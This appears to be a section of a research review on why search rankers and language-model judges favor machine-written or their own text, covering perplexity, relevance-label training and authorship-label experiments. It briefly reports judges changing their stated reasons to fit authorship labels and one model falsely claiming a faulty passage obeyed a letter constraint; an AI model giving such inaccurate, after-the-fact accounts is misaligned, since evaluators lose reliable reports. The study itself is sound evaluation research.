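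Dai and colleagues found that search rankers often place a machine-written version of a passage above the human original, although the two mean the same thing, and called this source bias. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributed it to perplexity.

In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote human-written documents at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, so lower temperatures give more predictable text. A ranker called ANCE gave higher scores to the versions written at lower temperatures. On each of three collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8. Averaging over many documents removes most of the variation between them, so this correlation does not show that perplexity largely determines a single document's score. Temperature can also change other features, such as how unusual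 the wording is.

### The causal graph and two-stage regression

To estimate the effect of perplexity, Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In their graph, a document's source, human or machine, affects the ranker's score only by changing perplexity. The document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its true relevance, and both affect the score, so simply correlating perplexity with scores would mix the effect of perplexity with that of meaning.

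If the graph is right, the source can serve as an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. The first regression predicts perplexity from the source, and the second predicts the score from that predicted perplexity. Since there are only two sources, this amounts to dividing one average difference by another:

effect of perplexity = (mean score of machine versions − mean score of human versions) / (mean perplexity of machine versions − mean perplexity of human versions)

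For example, if the machine versions scored 2 points higher and had a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimated effect would be −0.2 score points per point of perplexity.

The table gives the estimates for general web searches (DL19), biomedical searches (TREC-COVID) and scientific papers (SCIDOCS). An asterisk marks p < 0.05. Rankers use different score scales, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

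| Ranker | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, as the perplexity explanation predicts, and ten of these are statistically significant.

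But the method assumes that machine rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, and this assumption is what most needs testing. Rewriting can also change sentence structure, word choice and length, or make the main point more explicit. If rankers reward any of these directly, the regression still attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity. The estimates show that these rankers usually scored machine versions higher, but they can't show that perplexity was the reason.

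### Why predicting words might affect ranking

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why perplexity might affect a ranker. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Its error on this task, L1, measures how unpredictable a passage is, and the ranker's error, L2, is the relevance score with its sign reversed. For a passage embedding d, they derive

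∂L2/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L1/∂d

where K contains only positive numbers and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In their argument, a small change in wording that makes a passage easier to predict therefore also raises its relevance score.

The proof relies on strong simplifications. It replaces a nonlinear step in BERT's word prediction with a linear one, and it assumes that the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant passage point in exactly the same direction. It also assumes that training BERT to rank passages doesn't change how its embeddings relate to its word predictions.

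The argument implies that better word predictors should also be better rankers, and five of the six rankers fit this pattern. This supports the argument only indirectly, because a model that understands language better could improve at both tasks without using perplexity to rank.

### Correcting scores for perplexity

The proposed remedy subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

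corrected score = original score − (effect of perplexity) × perplexity

The effect is usually negative, so less predictable passages gain. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect from 128 training examples for DL19 and applied the same value to all three collections. They measured source bias as the difference in ranking quality between human and machine passages, as a percentage of the average of the two. Negative values mean machine passages ranked higher.

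On DL19, the correction changed the BERT ranker's bias from −23.7 to +5.9 and TAS-B's from −49.2 to −10.0. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points, but the BERT ranker's fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID.

The correction reduces the bias on DL19, but this does not confirm that perplexity causes it. The estimated effect comes from the score gap between human and machine text, so adjusting for any other feature that separated the two equally well should also reduce the gap. The correction overshot badly on the scientific papers, where ANCE went from almost no bias (−1.6) to strongly favoring human passages (+26.3). If perplexity affected scores equally everywhere, a correction estimated on one collection should not create a large bias on another.

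### Following rankers through training

The early studies of source bias tested rankers after their final training, which for most included MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, instead tested four rankers before and after training on such labeled data. They used SciFact, a set of scientific claims with 5,183 documents, and NQ320K, a set of search questions with 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 wrote a version of every document.

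Each ranker started from a checkpoint trained without relevance labels and was then trained on MS MARCO, on the human passages of the test collection, or on Llama 2's versions of those passages. The table shows the bias in which passage ranked first, on a scale from −200 to +200, with SciFact before the slash and NQ320K after it. Negative values again mean a bias toward machine text.

| Ranker | No labeled training | MS MARCO | Human passages from the collection | Machine versions of those passages |
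|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +20 / +18 | −26 / −23 | −17 / +96 | −57 / −50 |
| E5 | −117 / +51 | −38 / −17 | −10 / +44 | −17 / −6 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11 / −96 | −76 / +7 | +17 / +46 | −25 / +16 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8 / −91 | −71 / −5 | −10 / +33 | −55 / −4 |

Before labeled training, the rankers had no common preference. E5, for example, strongly favored machine text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favored machine text, whatever the ranker's earlier preference. Three of the eight results moved away from machine text during training, from an extreme preference for it to a weaker one or none, so the shift toward machine text was less consistent than Xion and Nejdl describe.

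Some of the retrained rankers also performed poorly. One AugTriever version put the relevant human passage first for only 3.0% of SciFact queries and the machine version first for 6.7%. With 300 queries, its bias of −76 comes from about 9 successes for human passages and 20 for machine ones. Contriever gives better evidence because it remained a good ranker and its preference reversed on both collections.

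The last two columns show the most direct experiment. Contriever strongly favored human text (+96) after training on human passages from NQ320K, but favored machine text (−50) after training on Llama 2's versions of those passages. The questions and the passages' meaning were the same, so the wording of the training passages must have caused most of the difference. However, the training passages came from the collection that the rankers later searched, so part of the effect may be familiarity with particular passages rather than a general preference for a style.

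### The ranker's own perplexity

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation using the ranker's own perplexity. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to the trained ranker to estimate how predictable each passage was to it. For each query, they checked whether the version with lower perplexity, human or machine, also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, the lower-perplexity version should score higher much more than half the time.

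On SciFact, it happened in 42.2% of cases for Contriever before labeled training and in 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. The rates for E5, the only other ranker tested this way, and for NQ320K were also close to or below 50%. With about 300 pairs, 46.1% is compatible with chance. The trained Contriever favored machine text, so this is evidence against a simple preference for text that the ranker finds predictable.

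The weak point is the attached layer, which was trained on BERT's original embeddings. If training for search changed those embeddings a lot, the layer would produce noisy perplexities, and agreement would be close to chance even if predictability mattered. But Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that ranking and word prediction stay linked, and that assumption would also fail in this case.

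### What relevance labels teach

Xion and Nejdl left open why labeled training on human-written passages would favor machine text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, propose that the labels are biased. The passages that people mark as relevant tend to be clear and well edited, while the rest of the collection includes much messier text. A ranker can therefore score better in training by favoring clean prose, and machine text is usually clean.

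One study compared 13 rankers on 14 collections. It measured preference as the share of the top five places held by human passages minus the share held by machine passages, with higher places counting more. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on all 14 collections. The other eight had mixed preferences, and some strongly favored human text.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the label-free rankers on MS MARCO. Of the 42 results, 34 moved toward machine text and 38 ended up favoring it. SimCSE went from +0.384 to −0.053 on MS MARCO. As in the experiment by Xion and Nejdl, most of the results that didn't move toward machine text had started with a stronger preference for it.

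Length alone does not explain the preference. Rankers can favor short passages, and most of the machine passages were shorter than the human ones. When the researchers used machine versions longer than the human originals, the preference weakened, but 64 of the 70 results for label-trained rankers still favored machine text.

The proposed mechanism can be written as a formula. During training, the ranker has to tell a relevant passage from negatives, which are passages that serve as wrong answers. The ideal score for this task is the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among relevant passages than among negatives. It splits into a part for meaning and a part for surface features:

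score = log[p₊(meaning) / p₋(meaning)] + log[p₊(surface | meaning) / p₋(surface | meaning)] + constant

Here p₊ is the probability among relevant passages and p₋ the probability among negatives, both for a given query. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 30% of the relevant ones and 20% of the negatives have a polished style. The ranker learns to add log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 to the score of a polished passage and log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 to that of an unpolished one. It therefore scores a polished passage 0.54 higher than an unpolished one with the same meaning, even though polish doesn't affect whether the passage answers the query.

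In MS MARCO, relevant passages had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection by 0.21 standard deviations, and machine versions had lower perplexity than human ones by 0.27. Relevant passages and machine versions also used slightly rarer words. In the embeddings, the shift from human to machine text pointed partly in the same direction as the shift from non-relevant to relevant passages. A permutation test showed that this alignment was very unlikely to be due to chance.

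### Changing the negatives

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained BERT rankers on the same queries and relevant passages but changed the negatives, the passages a ranker learns to score low. Polish helps the ranker when negatives come from the whole collection, but not when they come from passages that people marked as relevant to other queries, because those should be about as polished as the right answers.

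| Source of negatives | Average preference | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| These plus similar passages from the collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only similar passages from the collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Relevant passages for other queries, chosen for similarity | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row controls for task difficulty. Negatives from the whole collection also resembled the query more closely, which makes the task harder and might have caused the preference. When similar negatives were chosen only from passages relevant to other queries, the preference stayed at −0.023, so the source of the negatives mattered more than their similarity to the query.

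The averages somewhat overstate the effect of changing the negatives, because preferences for human text on some collections partly cancel preferences for machine text on others. The average size of the preference, regardless of direction, was 0.099 with the second kind of negatives and 0.050 with the first, so using the first kind roughly halved it.

This experiment shows that the contrast between right and wrong answers in training can create a preference for machine text, but not which surface feature the ranker learned. Over 57.6 million query-document pairs, perplexity correlated with the scores of five rankers at only −0.033 to −0.021. These correlations give little reason to single out perplexity, though they understate its possible role in source bias. Most of the variation in the scores comes from relevance, but two versions of one passage are about equally relevant, so a small bonus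 can decide which ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues removed the component of each embedding that, on average, separates human from machine text. On five collections, this left 51% of the original bias, while the perplexity correction by Wang and colleagues left 65%. This comparison also suggests that perplexity captures only part of what the rankers learned.

The two 2026 studies found opposite effects from similar training data. A ranker trained only on Natural Questions, Google's collection of search questions with Wikipedia answers, favored machine text on all 14 of Huang and colleagues' collections, with an average of −0.263. Training on passages from NQ320K, which comes from the same source, made all four of Xion and Nejdl's rankers favor human text. The rankers may have used different kinds of negatives, and Xion and Nejdl tested theirs on the collection they had trained on. Neither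 study varied these factors on the Natural Questions data, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

### Different measurements of perplexity

These studies all report perplexity, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Model that computes perplexity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | The judge | Whole answer, given the request |
| Zhou and colleagues | The judge | Only the words that carry the answer, in the judge's phrasing |
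| Wang and colleagues | BERT, for every ranker | Hidden words, given the words on both sides |
| Xion and Nejdl | The ranker, with BERT's word-prediction layer | Hidden words, given the words on both sides |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, for every ranker | Each word, given the words before it |

The perplexity explanation holds that a judge favors text that is predictable to that judge. Only Wataoka and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Xion and Nejdl measured predictability to the judge itself. When BERT or Llama 3 computes perplexity for every ranker, the number measures how conventional the text is by an outside standard. The difference matters because a ranker could learn to favor conventional text as a style even if the text is not especially predictable to that ranker.

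Xion and Nejdl's negative result does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues' finding, because rankers may favor text that has low perplexity under BERT even if the perplexity they compute themselves has no effect on their rankings. That would be a learned preference for certain surface features, which is closer to the learned-style explanation.

### From rankers to chat models

The size of source bias in search rankers is not a guide to its size in chat models, because the two work too differently. A ranker computes one kind of score and follows no instructions, while a chat model judges text according to a prompt. The training mechanism behind the bias could more easily apply to both, since reward models also learn from contrasts between preferred and rejected texts. However, training a chat model on the learned reward would also raise the likelihood it assigns to the kind of text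 the reward favors.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, show how much the task can affect chat models' judgments. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using passages found by a search. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO. Both models then rated each original and its two paraphrases from 1 to 5, once for general quality and once for suitability for answering the question.

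The table shows how far the machine versions scored above the human ones.

| Judge and collection | Quality: GPT-3.5's version | Quality: Llama 2's version | Suitability: GPT-3.5's version | Suitability: Llama 2's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
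| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Both judges rated machine text significantly higher in quality than human text. Chen and colleagues call this self-preference, but GPT-3.5 rated Llama 2's versions above its own, so a shared preference for machine text fits the results better. Ratings also rose as perplexity, measured by the older model GPT-2, fell. On Natural Questions, perplexity was 36.1 for the human passages, 24.7 for GPT-3.5's versions and 19.4 for Llama 2's. With only three kinds of text to compare, this pattern could easily have another cause.

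When GPT-3.5 rated the same passages for suitability instead, its preference for machine text was no longer significant. The effect of wording on a judge's ratings can therefore vary with the task. But changing the task did not always remove the bias. Llama 2's preference shrank on MS MARCO and more than doubled on Natural Questions.

In another test, the models answered a question from two passages, one written by a human and one by the model itself. One passage gave a true answer and the other a false one. When the human passage was true, the models used its answer in 67% to 81% of cases. When the model's own passage was true, the rate differed by less than one percentage point for each model and collection, so authorship had almost no effect on which answer the models used.

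Chen and colleagues gave the models two true passages and asked which one they had used. The choices were roughly neutral overall, but this result is less certain because GPT-3.5 strongly favored whichever passage came first. Both models favored their own text more when both passages were false, so the facts may have limited the preference without removing it.

The neutrality also depended on how the models had written the passages. In a smaller test with 100 passages, the models wrote from a question and its answer instead of paraphrasing human text. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, while Llama 2 chose them 38% and 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 favored them because they addressed the question closely. That is a difference in content and focus, which paraphrasing mostly preserves, and a judge could favor these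 passages for it without preferring predictable prose.

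## Experiments on self-recognition and authorship labels

Researchers have tested the self-recognition explanation by training models to recognize their own text and checking whether their preferences changed. In other experiments, they kept the text the same and changed the author named in the prompt.

### Training models to recognize their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues ran the first causal test, using 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize the articles, which also came with human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to another one and asked either which was better or which it had written.

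Without extra training, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all picked out their own summaries from a pair more than half the time, and GPT-4 was right in 73.5% of cases. All three were most accurate when the other summary was written by a human. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the other two models. The task was harder when a model saw only one summary, and only GPT-4 then showed any real ability. Even so, its average confidence that it had written a summary stayed below 20% for every source, including its own summaries.

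The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the authorship question, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries also increased, although the training examples had nothing to do with quality. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

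This result would be expected if recognition causes preference, but fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same two models on five tasks unrelated to authorship. Three concerned the summaries' length, vowel count and readability, and the other two were always answering "1" and answering at random. These versions fell on the same line relating recognition to preference, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning had not distorted the relationship.

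Some of these controls are weaker than they appear, because a model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both questions once the two orders are averaged, whether or not recognition affects preference.

Position bias could also produce much of the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Before fine-tuning, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed Llama 2's answers in 89% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and GPT-4's in 25%. Suppose a model prefers its own summary in 90% of the pairs where position doesn't decide the answer. Its self-preference score will be 54% if position decides 89% of pairs, but 82% if fine-tuning cuts that share to 20%, even though its underlying preference hasn't changed. Its recognition score would rise for the same reason. The fine-tuned models did give more confident answers to paired questions, as they would if position mattered less.

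Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, since better summaries would deserve a stronger preference. On average, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, scoring those from the fine-tuned models 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral, so better writing didn't cause the stronger preference. A judge might still label a summary as its own because it rates the summary highly, and this check doesn't test for that. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence and say that the experiments can't fully establish the causal claim.

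### Models claim text they consider good

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* asked models nearly identical questions about the authorship and quality of summaries, code, open-ended answers and answers to safety-related questions. When models compared two texts, their answers to the two questions largely matched. The rate at which a model preferred its own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the rate at which it recognized that text, depending on the kind of text. When models judged one text at a time, the figure was lower, at 4% to 75%, partly because both rates were closer to chance.

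Recognition also depended on how strong the other model was. In the standard paired test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other model's on the public leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Judges were almost always right against much weaker models. Against stronger ones, their accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, because they claimed the stronger model's text as their own more often than not.

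This quality heuristic explains only part of recognition. The difference in ratings accounted for about a quarter to a third of the variation in each judge's accuracy. Estimated accuracy against an equally rated model was above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and the interval excluded chance for 17 of them. Most of these models therefore had some real ability to recognize their own text, though the study did not control for cues such as length or correctness.

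The heuristic makes many correlations between recognition and preference hard to interpret. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two when the judge's own answer was wrong. But a judge that mistakes its wrong answer for a right one has a reason to both choose it and claim it as its own. The same mistake could explain why judges in Pombal and colleagues' study were more lenient toward failed code that they claimed as their own.

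### Training a judge to claim another model's text

Training experiments give better evidence about the direction of causation. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* fine-tuned three models on the authorship question and then used them as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Each judge ranked its base model's answers alongside those of other models.

They also trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own. This moved the judges' preference to the other model, which the researchers argued should not have happened if the first kind of training had only made the judges more sensitive to style. The table shows the results of training on paired texts.

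| Judge | Text it learned to claim | Change in that text's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Its own | Up 0.76 places |
| Qwen 3 30B | Its own | Up 0.45 places |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3 30B's | Up 1.14 places |
| Qwen 3 30B | GPT-OSS 120B's | Up 0.33 places |

This is the strongest evidence that a change in recognition can change preference. It also shows that the preference need not follow true authorship, because GPT-OSS 20B came to favor text it had not written.

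The result may have a simpler explanation. During training, the model repeatedly picked one kind of text from two options, and this habit may have carried over to questions about quality without any belief about authorship. The effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task, as this explanation predicts. A useful control would train the model to pick the same texts in answer to a question unrelated to authorship, then test whether its quality rankings changed as much.

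Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. It ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training, although it chose them more often when asked directly which text was better. The paper suggests that the drop was noise or that the small model had trouble applying a yes/no skill to a ranking. The experiments show that recognition training can create self-preference in some judges, but not how much of an ordinary judge's self-preference comes from recognition.

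### Failures to name the author

Without special training, models can be very poor at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read the texts one at a time and said whether it had written each one. A model that always said no would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

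When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves, and GPT-4.1 named itself every time.

In their written reasoning, the models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and credited them with high-quality writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because the text contained a "not merely X but Y" construction. The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

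These errors seem to come from the quality heuristic. A model tends to label the better text as its own when the only options are "mine" and "not mine", but tends to attribute it to famous models when they are also options.

Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference and consider familiar style a more plausible one. Their results weaken the recognition explanation, but a model with low accuracy can still have some ability to recognize its own text. A model that names itself every time will score exactly 10%, however well it can tell the texts apart. GPT-5 sometimes answered no to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship. A judge that compares two answers also has more information than one that reads a single text.

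### More confident predictions on a model's own text

A model might also process its own text differently without being able to report that it wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured the entropy of each prediction:

H = −sum of p × log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two, and higher when it spreads it over more. Unlike perplexity, entropy depends only on the prediction, not on the token that actually comes next.

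Five post-trained models, including Llama 3.1 70B, were given their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of the five models' predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the difference can't be due to one model's answers being easier for all of them to continue. The base version of Llama, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no difference in entropy between the post-trained Llama's answers and the other models'.

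The difference also grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to between 0.1 and 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

OLMo 3 32B has published checkpoints from each stage of training, which show when the difference in entropy appeared. The base model showed no difference. After fine-tuning on example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After preference training with DPO, it was lower wherever the text appeared. A final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

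Where the text appears in the conversation matters because a judge usually reads both answers in the user's message. In OLMo, the difference appeared for text in the user's message only with preference training. This fits the view that post-training changes how a model responds to text like its own, but the evidence comes from a single model.

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. They added one token to a fixed text, varying how likely that token was, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly fit

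relative change in entropy = a × (S − H)/H + b

Here H is the entropy before the token, and S is the token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. The fraction is zero when S equals H, the average surprise under the model's prediction. More surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction. The constant a was similar in every setting, but b was close to zero for web text and strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token of average surprise.

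The researchers also found internal activity that tracked surprise, and shifting it toward higher surprise raised entropy. A model's own text rarely surprises it, so this mechanism could lower entropy without any representation of authorship. The finding is therefore equally compatible with familiarity and recognition.

These experiments measure only prediction. The models never judged which answer was better, so the results do not show that lower entropy makes a judge favor a text.

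Experiments with Llama 3.1 70B suggest why different tests of recognition can disagree. The model could often report that someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. It did this by comparing the supplied text with an intended topic it had stored while reading the question. When the researchers changed the stored topic, the report changed too. The information behind these reports lay outside the internal activity that tracked surprise and entropy. Models can therefore fail at explicit questions about authorship, as in the study by Bai and colleagues, and still predict their own text more confidently.

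### "Your own" against "another language model"

Authorship labels let researchers separate the effect of a judge's belief about the author from the effect of the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The selections carried no prose style of their own, but a simple statistical classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly.

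After controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points across eight judges. They excluded two others that gave at least 81% of their scores on just two adjacent values. With those two included, the average was 0.18 points and statistically significant. A further analysis of all ten judges allowed the effect to differ between them and found no significant average, but the effect varied widely among judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Self-preference therefore disappeared only on average, and some judges may still favor or disfavor their own selections.

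For the label experiment, the researchers paired the judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection separately, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Average score, "your own" | Average score, "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
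| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored an average of 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the other label, while their true source made almost no difference. The gap ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality, which measures how closely the story elements depend on one another. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

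Six judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own, and lower when they were labeled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for selections labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

Only one of the two phrases mentions a language model, so part of the lower score could be a penalty for machine work in general rather than for work by others. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help separate the two penalties.

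The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and a different model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it did not simply make judges more generous. The judges may have associated their own ideas with being original and less practical, though the experiment did not test this.

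Authorship labels can therefore cause self-preference, but the blind scores suggest that judges mostly did not infer authorship on their own in this task.

### Model names as labels

Real model names have had weaker and less consistent effects. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary with their own name in one of the two news collections. Neither model changed clearly in the other collection, and Llama 2 showed no clear change in either.

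*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared rankings of the same medical answers with and without the generators' names. Without names, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. With names, the advantage fell slightly, to 1.15. If judges mainly favored answers they knew to be their own, the names should have increased the advantage.

A model may not know its own exact name, which could explain why a label with that name has a different effect from "your own." Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of an unreleased model. A name may also carry a reputation that "your own" does not.

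Popov tested names placed more incidentally, in filenames. The judges in the first experiment scored four documents that Popov had written, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Sergey". They did not consistently give higher scores when the filename contained their own family's name rather than a rival's. On a ten-point scale, the average difference was −0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon.

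These averages combine very different results for different documents. Sonnet marked a book passage 0.56 points lower when it carried Claude's name than when it carried rival names, but marked a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher. The effect also depended on how the text reached Sonnet. In a small check on the exam answer, a filename with Claude's name raised the mark by 0.69 points over a neutral filename in the main setup, but by only 0.01 when another Claude model passed the text to Sonnet.

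The second experiment, with 90 machine-written texts, lets us compare the effects of the text and the name on the same judges. The first column below repeats each judge's self-preference under a neutral filename. The second compares the judge's own name with rival names on its own family's text, and the third compares AI names with human names on all the texts.

| Judge | Own family's text, no author named | Own name against rival names | AI names against human names |
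|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

In Sol and Argon, the text had an effect several times larger than the judge's own name did. In Sonnet, the judge's own name made no significant difference. The self-recognition explanation predicts a preference that follows the label, and these results don't look like that.

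All three judges gave lower marks under AI names than under human names. On Popov's own documents, however, Sol and Argon gave marks 0.09 and 0.20 points lower under AI names than under the name Sergey and the neutral filename taken together, while Sonnet gave marks 0.12 points higher.

### Human and AI labels

The preference for human names was much stronger in the literary experiments by Haverals and Martin. Judges chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect. One passage was Queneau's, in translation, and a language model wrote the other. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

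The first experiment compared 556 people with 13 models and used only GPT-4's passages. The second used 14 models as both generators and judges. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written passage.

| Labels | People, GPT-4's passages | Models, GPT-4's passages | Models, all 14 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |

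Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models showed a larger label effect than people did. In the second experiment, the effect was 25.8 points.

The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the judges might have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the models, first using the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", then "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect was similar in size both times, so fame can't explain most of it.

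One exercise required avoiding the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. Queneau's translated passage followed the rule, and GPT-4's broke it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's passage in 28.9% of runs when it was correctly labeled and in 63.9% when the label named a human author. People chose it less often under the human label, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7% under the correct one, though only about 30 people saw each version. Some models' responses defended the faulty passage as readable, and GPT-4o Mini's included the false claim that the passage contained no "e".

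The models' explanations often changed along with the labels. In the second experiment, a judge changed its choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons between correct and swapped labels. In almost all of these cases, it also used at least one criterion to support the opposite passage from before. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words under the human label and dismissed them as excessive under the AI label. The models explained their choices after making them, so the explanations may be justifications rather than causes.

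Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the bias from human writing about AI, and that preference training strengthened it by treating human judgments as the standard. They did not test models from before and after preference training, so the second part is untested.

People can also like machine-written text while disliking the AI label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated machine-written advice higher than human-written advice (4.05 against 3.46), whatever its label. They also rated advice higher when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written (3.91 against 3.60). Information about the source can bias people more than models, as *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports for judgments of logical fallacies.

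### What the labels imply about unlabeled text

The second literary experiment is the most direct comparison, because the same 14 judges read the same passages under each condition. They chose the machine-written passage slightly more often than Queneau's when there were no labels, and clearly less often when the passages were correctly labeled. If they had favored machine text because they knew a machine wrote it, correct labels should not have made them choose it less.

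GPT-3.5 shows a larger contrast across two studies. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, it favored GPT-4's unlabeled descriptions over human ones. In the first literary experiment, a version of GPT-3.5 had the strongest preference for passages labeled as human-written. The tasks differed, but a general liking for AI authors would explain only the first result.

When judges mark down text labeled as AI but choose machine prose when it is unlabeled, their preference must come from something in the text, such as its style, predictability or content, and not from a liking for known AI authorship. This agrees with Żatuchin's finding that judges shared a preference for machine text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. Labels can't show which property of the text matters, so researchers have to rewrite the texts to find out.

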